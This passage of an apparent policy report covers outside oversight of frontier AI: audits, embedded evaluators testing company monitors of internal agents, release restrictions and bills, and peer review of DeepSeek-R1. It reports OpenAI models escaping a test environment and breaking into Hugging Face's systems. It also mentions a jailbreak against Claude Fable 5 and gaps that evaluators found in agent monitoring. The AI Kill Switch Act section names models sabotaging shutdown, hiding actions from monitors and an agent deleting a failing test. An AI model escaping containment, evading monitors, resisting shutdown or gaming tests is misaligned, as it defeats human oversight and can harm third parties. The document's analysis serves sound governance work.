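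One remedy is to study the model's behavior outside tests. Evaluators can read records of its ordinary work or examine versions saved during training, since bad behavior sometimes appears halfway through training and is no longer visible in the finished model. The company holds these records and saved versions, so a government laboratory that receives only the finished model can't see them.

### Private auditors

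Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits starting January 1, 2028. The statute, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is narrower than the examination of "model risks and mitigations" that Mondaq describes. An auditor can truthfully certify that a company has followed a weak safety framework, so a clean audit would not mean that its models are safe.

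The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though this presumably excludes the audit fee. An auditor who wants next year's contract therefore still has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, so American law requires audit firms to disclose in writing every year any relationship that might affect their independence. It also makes senior audit staff wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client. Mondaq's summary of the Illinois law mentions neither protection.

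Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are professional rules that took decades to develop. Frontier AI has nothing comparable yet, so the first auditors will largely decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. The company must publish a "high-level summary" of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency agency and attorney general can get the report itself on request.

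Illinois relies on the developer to pick somebody competent. Two California bills deal with who is fit to do the checking. SB 813 would give the task to private "independent verification organizations", the IVOs in the title of CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. As drafted in 2025, the bill had the state attorney general approve these organisations, and a developer that earned their certification would have had a stronger defence if sued over harm from its model. That gives companies a good reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier, so much would depend on whether the attorney general withdrew approval from bad ones. The more modest AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and take complaints about misconduct.

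Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, which is closer to AISI's work than to an audit of paperwork.

The most prominent promise of audits so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no legal force. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

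Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, including for any tendency to hack into systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

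The accord lets the companies decide almost everything that determines how independent an auditor is. It names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and the companies will meet among themselves to agree on standards. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or report them to the government. But the accord may still matter, because its text states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Six companies that have publicly called outside audits "critical" would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring them.

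### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider can't easily judge how safely a company uses its own models, because that depends on a working system that changes from week to week. An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually with a desk in the developer's office and a laptop the developer provides. Regulators in other industries have long worked this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal examiners keep a permanent presence in the largest banks.

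METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Such monitors are often AI models that read what agents do and flag anything suspicious. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. One left some of the agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is good evidence that being at Anthropic helped the evaluator find it.

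The exercise was small and covered a subset of the monitoring systems. The published account doesn't mention any check of whether somebody at Anthropic reads the alerts and acts in time. The two sides had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. All four also answered a long questionnaire, and none had the right to approve the report. A questionnaire can cover more companies than placing an evaluator in a company's office, but it depends on truthful answers.

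The next embedded assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned two days, then invited them back twice so that it could answer questions and supply records missing from the earlier material. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of their visit.

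OpenAI set the dates the evaluators could examine. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing a repeat, and checking the claims in its report, which METR saw only after publication. The evaluators could not run the internal model involved or look directly at data from the company's infrastructure. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with an estimated 10% of the activity missing. The three evaluators could not read all of the transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

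The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, evaluators can describe what agents did and how they reasoned, but can do little to explain why training produced such behaviour.

The arrangement has since spread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to permanent embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised employee-like access. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's agent monitoring. They too found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Two companies have now let outsiders attack their monitoring, and the outsiders found serious gaps both times, so other developers' monitoring probably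 has gaps too.

### Seven decisions about an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues identify seven matters that a developer and its evaluators have to settle, and recommend how to settle each. Most of the authors work at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The group includes Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, whose earlier proposals are mentioned above. They favour this kind of oversight but also list its drawbacks.

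| Question | Options | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can reach; whether models pursue the goals their developer intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Testing systems; talking to staff; reading documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
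| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; permanently | Permanently |
| When do they come? | When the developer likes; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
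| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; the government | A senior employee, then the board, with the government as a later addition |

Examining systems, staff and documents together helps because each can expose gaps in the others. For example, a policy may require someone to review every alert, but an engineer may admit that nobody has time, and a live test can show how long alerts wait. Staff may also withhold information or move an awkward conversation to a channel the evaluators can't see. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers grant any request for relevant information unless they can give a specific reason for refusing.

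Stationing inspectors permanently at developers is the most ambitious recommendation and the hardest to staff. The argument for it is that agents, permissions and monitors change constantly, so a finding from March may be out of date by June. Counting five-day weeks, the March, summer and October engagements together took about 63 working days, roughly one employee's work for a quarter. Two resident inspectors at each of five developers would together work more than that every two weeks.

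Few organisations can do this work, and their staff also test models before release and do research. Qualified people may be harder to find than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but few people understand how a frontier model is trained, and developers want to hire them too. Illinois's audits will add to the demand for them from 2028. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the state's compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the revenue test will exempt smaller developers from the audit.

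The shortage makes independence harder to protect. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to share their views. Nuclear regulators rotate inspectors to reduce this risk. Banning evaluators from taking jobs at companies they have just assessed removes another temptation. But rotation requires extra evaluators, and the ban makes them harder to recruit. Charnock and colleagues accept disclosure of conflicts of interest where nothing stricter is practical, and suggest that the evaluators' off-site colleagues review the findings.

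METR tries to stay independent of the developers it evaluates, but it still relies on them. It took no payment from OpenAI for the summer review, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it values at roughly $400,000. Its work also depends on good relations with the companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. They write that this influenced some decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator that relies on voluntary access would face the same pressure, however honest it is.

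Companies worry that an evaluator who sits among their engineers will overhear things unrelated to safety, and that what evaluators learn could reach a competitor or an attacker. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one of them, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Working on site, on the developer's machines, reduces the risk of leaks, and Charnock and colleagues count this as a main advantage over remote access.

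Lawyers may worry more that a court could order a company to hand over an evaluator's findings, as a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, the most careful developers take on this legal risk by inviting evaluators in, and developers that refuse avoid it. This is a fairly strong argument for making assessments compulsory.

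Control over the text mostly determines what the public learns. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the summer report apart from a general description of the scope and terms. In response, METR opened the report with a statement that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. This is useful because readers who can't see the redactions at least know whether the evaluators objected to them. Amodei has proposed narrower rights for Anthropic, which could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but could not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a lot, since revealing a serious flaw in a company's monitoring would nearly always hurt its business.

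An evaluator might find something serious and the company might do nothing about it. METR's public account of the March pilot describes no procedure for this. The two sides may never have needed one, since Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. Charnock and colleagues propose sending unresolved concerns to the board and eventually, in grave cases, to a government body. They concede that developers may resist government involvement while participation is voluntary.

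It's also unclear which American body would investigate. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams after the Hugging Face incident wrote that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. CAISI has much of the expertise but can't compel anyone to cooperate. A state attorney general can sue, but would probably have to bring in outside engineers.

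## Who could set binding standards or stop a release?

METR, AISI and CAISI can report a serious flaw in a model but can't keep the model off the market. The state laws mostly hold companies to their own safety frameworks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately.

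Governments could close this gap in four ways. A standards body could write rules that become binding, or an agency could require a licence before training or release. Officials could have the power to restrict a model already on sale. Or a rule agreed in advance could specify the response to a given test result.

An invented case shows how these designs differ. A developer has annual revenue of $8 billion and has spent $15 billion on AI over three years. It plans to release a model called Juniper on May 17, 2027. On May 3, outside testers finish testing its safeguards. In 6 of 40 attempts, they got detailed help with making a dangerous virus. The company thinks this help wouldn't get a novice very far, and nobody has been harmed.

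### Standards that become binding

The American electricity grid shows how an industry's own standards can become law. For decades the North American Electric Reliability Corporation wrote rules that power companies followed voluntarily. After the blackout of August 2003, Congress allowed a federal commission to approve those rules and make them mandatory. The industry's engineers still draft them, but the commission can send a draft back, and a company that breaks an approved rule can be fined.

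In the United States, CAISI writes guidance for frontier AI that nobody has to follow. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft law that would have established CAISI in statute and given it up to $100 million a year for three years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that CAISI's standards would have remained voluntary. OpenAI published its own blueprint that week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI, along with a federal law that adopts the main state requirements and then overrides the states.

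In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a plan that went further. NIST would write standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify compliance before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The plan is only an outline, but Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it again now that her party has won the Senate.

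A binding standard's effect on Juniper would depend on how specific the standard was. If it required developers to test their safeguards against skilled attackers and fix what they found, the company could patch the six successful attacks, declare the problem solved and release on time. The regulator would then have to argue that the patch was inadequate. If the standard set a maximum success rate for attackers, the regulator could act at once, though the company could contest the penalty in court. But people would have to agree on that rate beforehand, and a standard in force in May 2027 would probably reflect models and attacks from a year or two earlier.

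### Licensing

Under licensing, a model stays off the market until an agency approves it, so delay hurts the company instead of the public. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing in 2023, as CSIS recalls. A 2024 Senate bill, published on GovInfo, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models and the chips and cloud computing behind them. Even the Trump administration briefly considered something similar after the Mythos release, when the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe".

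China has come closest to this design. Companies must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a generative AI service to the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and for at least 90% of its sampled answers to be acceptable. This shows that a government can set numerical thresholds for a release. But the standard mostly covers forbidden content, which officials can judge by reading the answers. It is much harder to judge whether an answer would help somebody make a weapon.

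Under licensing, the company could not release Juniper on May 17 unless it had satisfied the agency that the model was safe enough. Appealing a refusal would be of limited use, because the model would normally stay off the market while a court considered the appeal. If the testers had exaggerated the danger, everyone who would have used Juniper would lose out in the meantime.

A licence to *train* wouldn't have caught this problem, because the agency would have decided before Juniper existed. It could have looked only at the planned computing power and the company's security and track record.

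### The American restrictions of June 2026

President Trump issued an executive order on voluntary testing in the first days of June. Less than two weeks later, his administration caused two models to go offline.

In the second week of June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of Claude Mythos 5, which it had opened to very few people because of its hacking abilities. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak that might let attackers use Fable, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to its statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign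 Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were American. An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning, according to the headline of Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026). The company said the jailbreak also worked on models that had been on the market for months. If so, the marginal risk (the risk Fable added to what people could already do) may have been small. There was no public standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify such an order.

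On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he lifted the remaining controls. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that this followed a review of national security concerns. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable "and future models". An 18-day emergency therefore gave the government a continuing role in the release of future models, without any new law.

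The legal basis was export-control law, chiefly regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the directive covered Anthropic's staff. Reddie considers the government's authority unsettled. Export controls are meant for things that cross a border, but the weights of Fable and Mythos stay in the United States, and users abroad receive only the models' answers. A court might have clarified this, but the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

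The government does not seem to have formally ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI writes that the administration asked OpenAI to withhold the model temporarily, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited it to vetted partners after discussions with the government. Sam Altman accepted the need for testing but said he didn't like the idea of the government picking the customers.

ARI calls the two episodes a "de facto" licensing scheme. That fairly describes the effect, although an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria beforehand and appeal a refusal. The June executive order gave officials no power to block either model, and Fable came out within about ten days of the order, too soon for the month of early access it requests. A developer can still decline to take part, but it now knows that the Commerce Department has another way to stop a release. In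 Juniper's case, the department could send its letter on the day it heard about the test.

### Europe's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has had explicit powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

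If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but refusing one can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $240 million for Juniper's developer. The Commission may talk to the company first, and can make any commitments the company offers legally binding. The questions it put to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 seem to belong to the earliest stage of this process.

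A failed test could start the process for Juniper, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing it. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, the Commission would probably learn of the result from the company's pre-release report. Even then, Europeans could be using Juniper for weeks or months before any restriction. The company could challenge a restriction in the EU's courts, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

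### Two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced on July 23, 2026 would give American officials clearer emergency powers. Neither had become law by late November, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of Trahan and Obernolte's June draft. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Companies with revenue above $5 billion that had also spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years would have the heaviest duties. This threshold resembles the company-spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

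The bill would require each of the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate, but it would not require licences for the models themselves. The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. The Foundation for American Innovation favours using verifiers because they can change their methods as the science changes, while technical standards written into law are hard to update.

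The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that concludes a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then order a suspension. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, nearly half of what Juniper's developer earns in a day.

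This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It looks like a response to what happened in June, though a future administration could try to justify an export directive on other grounds. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. ARI opposes such preemption unless the federal law is strong, and its conditions include binding government standards and a clear procedure for pausing a deployment.

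For Juniper, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the verifier applies the word "imminent" to the test result. If it did, the Secretary would have the case by May 6 and could stop the release. The verifier might instead see no imminent catastrophe but now think that safeguards it had approved earlier were inadequate. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would then give the verifier seven days to report, the company seven days to reply, and the verifier another seven to judge the reply. If everyone took the full time, the verdict would arrive on May 24, a week after the release. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier model and supports the bill, wants to give officials tools to close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

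The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a narrower purpose. Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing would have to maintain the technical ability to limit the model or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do either. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not have its own switch, and that officials could begin with milder steps, such as reducing the model's computing power or disabling one capability.

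The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend also counts, even if it causes no harm. Read literally, this could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work. But orders would have to be proportionate, which would presumably keep the government from shutting down a model over that.

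Yet the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it would not cover Juniper's failure. It also appears to exclude models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face prompted the bill, but Anadolu Agency notes that the new power might not have applied to the break-in, because it happened during an evaluation.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), thinks officials are unlikely to be able to use a kill switch law quickly against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to meet only the official minimum. CSIS found that a shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts of California's vetoed SB 1047, and that later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York left it out.

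| Power to restrict | Who decides on Juniper | Is the failed test enough? | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive, as in June 2026 | Commerce Department | Yes | Same day | Little court review |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, if it leads to a serious and substantiated concern | No fixed deadline | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Only if the risk is imminent | Within days | Hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
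| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | No | Only after an incident | Secretary within 48 hours, or a federal appeals court within 60 days |

### Responses agreed in advance

American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and close for the day if it falls 20%. These thresholds are set in advance, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether a fall is serious enough to stop trading.

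The if-then commitments in companies' safety frameworks are meant to work similarly, but the company writes the rule, runs the test and can change both. ARI argues that in the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral is a partial version, because it is compulsory once a verifier finds an imminent risk, but the Secretary could still decide to do nothing.

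Suppose a law barred the release of any model whose safeguards failed in more than 10% of attempts. Juniper's safeguards failed in 15%, so the release would stop on May 3 without any official having to decide. The company could reasonably object that 40 attempts is a small sample. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would fail six or more times in 40 attempts about 21% of the time.

The obvious way to appeal would be to request another test, but the rule would have to limit the number of retests. If Juniper's true failure rate is 15%, it would still pass a 40-attempt test by luck about 26% of the time. With three retests and no improvement to the model, it would pass at least one about 60% of the time. The rule would also have to specify in advance the number of attempts in each test, the skill of the testers and what happens when two tests give different results.

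### The threshold that nobody has

The reason for setting the limit at 10% is also unclear. To base the limit on the danger itself, a regulator would need to know how a test result translates into harm. Suppose 100 people a year seriously tried to use Juniper to make a weapon, and 15 of them got the help they wanted. If that help raised each person's chance of success by one in a thousand, the model would add about one attack every 67 years. If it raised the chance by one in ten, the model would add three attacks every two years. The test result would be the same in both cases, and nobody has measured how much the help raises the chance of success.

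Any design that requires deciding whether a model is safe *enough* depends on this missing number. That includes standards with a numerical limit, licences that depend on safety, and pre-agreed triggers for stopping a release. It also includes the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, because the bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about Juniper, and the company would be free to hire the more optimistic one.

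Standards that only require developers to run tests or secure their weights don't need such a threshold. Emergency powers can also work without one, because an official uses judgement instead. That is why the June 2026 restrictions could come so quickly and seem so arbitrary to the company affected.

A government could still set a limit by convention. The 7% drop at which US stock exchanges halt trading isn't a scientific finding either, and it works partly because a mistaken halt lasts only 15 minutes. A provisional limit for AI models would be easier to defend if crossing it led to a short delay and a larger test rather than a ban.

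## What can peer review settle about a frontier model, and what can it not?

In peer review, independent experts examine a piece of research before a journal or conference accepts it. It is the closest thing scientists have to the outside checks on AI companies described in the previous two sections, and many would start from it when judging those checks. In September 2025, *Nature* published a paper on what is thought to be the first major large language model to go through peer review.

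### What reviewers check

A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually unpaid and often anonymous, who judge whether the method can support the conclusion. For a paper about an AI model, they may ask whether the comparison with rival models was fair, whether test questions had leaked into the training data, or whether another group could repeat the work from the description. They can request more experiments or weaker wording. The authors reply in writing, sometimes over several rounds, and the editor decides whether to publish the paper.

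Reviewers rarely repeat the work. They assume that the authors ran the experiments they describe and reported the numbers they got, so reviewers often miss a careful fabrication. With a frontier model they have little choice, because repeating the training would cost millions of dollars and require data the company keeps private. Acceptance means that qualified people looked for serious errors in what the authors showed them, and that the authors could fix any they found. Confidence in a result depends mostly on whether other groups later get the same result.

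Reviewers also judge only the claims a paper makes. If a paper says that a new training method works, and it does, the paper is sound even if the resulting model is dangerous.

### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025 along with a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. The reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), came out on September 17. It describes how the company trained a model to work through problems step by step without first showing it human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. On a 2024 American high school mathematics competition, an early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy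 during training. R1 itself had further training to make it more readable and more useful for ordinary questions.

According to *Scientific American*'s "Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper," a reprint of a report by *Nature*'s news staff, DeepSeek toned down language that treated the model as a person after reviewers commented. It also clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. Some of the humanlike language remains in the published paper, which describes an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to write "wait" much more often.

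Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, called its publication "a very welcome precedent". In an editorial, *Nature* encouraged other AI companies to submit their models.

The reviewers had less success with a dispute about the training data. According to press reports in January, researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have been a shortcut. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. The company adds in its supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but that it did not include these on purpose.

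DeepSeek did not publish the full training data, so outsiders can't check its denial that it used OpenAI's examples. Tunstall told the reporter that he couldn't be 100% sure the denial was true, but he was fairly confident because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's recipe and their results suggested that it worked well enough without those examples. The review got DeepSeek to put its denial on the record, but the replications did more to make it believable.

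### What the safety scores mean

Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate on its own, comparable with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as "superior" with DeepSeek's risk control system, a filter on DeepSeek's own service. The filter compares each question with a list of keywords and, if it finds a match, sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, which checks the answer against 11 written rules. The service can then retract the answer.

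The supplement reports that on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, R1 scored 89.3 out of 100 with the filter and 35.0 without it, while GPT-4o scored 72.7. The 35.0 is more relevant for downloaded copies of R1, because anyone can run them without the filter. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. DeepSeek recommends that other developers add a similar filter but can't make them do so.

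DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions about copyright, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", and says that R1 did well on benchmarks for other kinds of harm. If so, the score exaggerates the danger, since reproducing song lyrics is much less harmful than helping someone build a weapon. But the six public benchmarks in the table mostly test whether a model refuses bad requests and avoids bias. None measures how much a model's answers would help someone build a weapon, which the leading American companies try to assess under their safety frameworks.

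The comparison with other companies is also uneven. The other companies' scores include whatever filters they run, so R1 without a filter is being compared with complete products. DeepSeek ran the HarmBench tests itself and replaced the usual grading model, which it had found unreliable, with GPT-4o. It counted every refusal by a filter as a safe response. These choices are defensible, and because DeepSeek discloses all of them, a reader can see that "comparable with GPT-4o" rests on a rather rough comparison. The same claim would have been much harder to question in a press release.

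### Eight months

The review of DeepSeek's model finished about eight months after its release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has found that the leading model kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change roughly five times in eight months. A company that waited for peer review before each release would be selling outdated models, so companies will release first, as DeepSeek did.

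R1's training method stayed relevant longer than the model itself. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* in September that almost all the work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. The review was still useful to researchers who planned to build on the method.

### Later criticism

An AI governance researcher then published a critique of the paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, and explained it in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The critic makes three main complaints. DeepSeek gives few details about where its training data came from, how it collected the data, and whether there were problems of bias or copyright. Its safety tests are static, whereas real attackers adapt. And the paper doesn't discuss who is responsible if the model produces something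 harmful.

The complaint about data is the most serious, because it limits what others can verify. DeepSeek published the model's weights and samples of its data, so outsiders can run R1 but can't rebuild it. The complaint about static tests is fair, although DeepSeek also tested R1 against jailbreaks. Responsibility for harm is a question for legislators and courts, and reviewers of a technical paper could at most have asked DeepSeek to mention it.

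### The evidential inversion

R1 was easy for outsiders to scrutinize because its weights are public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and usually publish their safety claims themselves, without journal review.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the University of Oxford, describes an "evidential inversion" in frontier AI safety. It argues that researchers in most of machine learning expect more disclosure when a claim matters more, while in frontier AI safety the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce.

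Claims about AI models fall on a scale according to how much outsiders can check. For a standard image-recognition result, other researchers can usually get the code, the weights and a fixed set of test images. For a score on a general knowledge test, they can often get the questions. A developer that reports how many harmful requests its model refuses may publish only a summary figure. At the far end of the scale, a conclusion that a model poses little systemic risk may come with no method that an outsider could trace.

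Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a company's claim that an outside red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) found that the model gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a threshold. To check this, a reader would need to know what the red team tried, which kinds of weapon the tests covered, how much help would have crossed the threshold, and why the company set the threshold there. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that companies almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold. Without these, a reader can doubt the claim but has nothing specific to dispute.

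The claim that a model is safe enough to release also contains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Another laboratory could repeat a measurement, such as the finding that the model refused 94% of harmful requests, by using the same requests and the same model. Reviewers can ask a company to state and defend its risk threshold, but even excellent reviewers can't say how test results translate into harm, because, as the Juniper example showed, nobody has measured it.

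As evidence of general secrecy, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. That omission undermines test results, because a model that has already seen the questions may score well from memory. The index measures disclosure in general, so a company's score is weak evidence about any particular safety claim.

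The inversion that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They rated the types of claim themselves, drawing partly on two indexes of company practices, and didn't count how often outsiders had reproduced each type. Some of the pattern is also deliberate, because a complete set of questions and scoring rules for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons could be useful to someone seeking such weapons.

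Even companies that disclose a lot leave gaps. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and outside groups including AISI published evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure they could find, but note that Anthropic still redacted key sections of the risk assessment and relied substantially on its own methods.

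### Repeating a bad measurement

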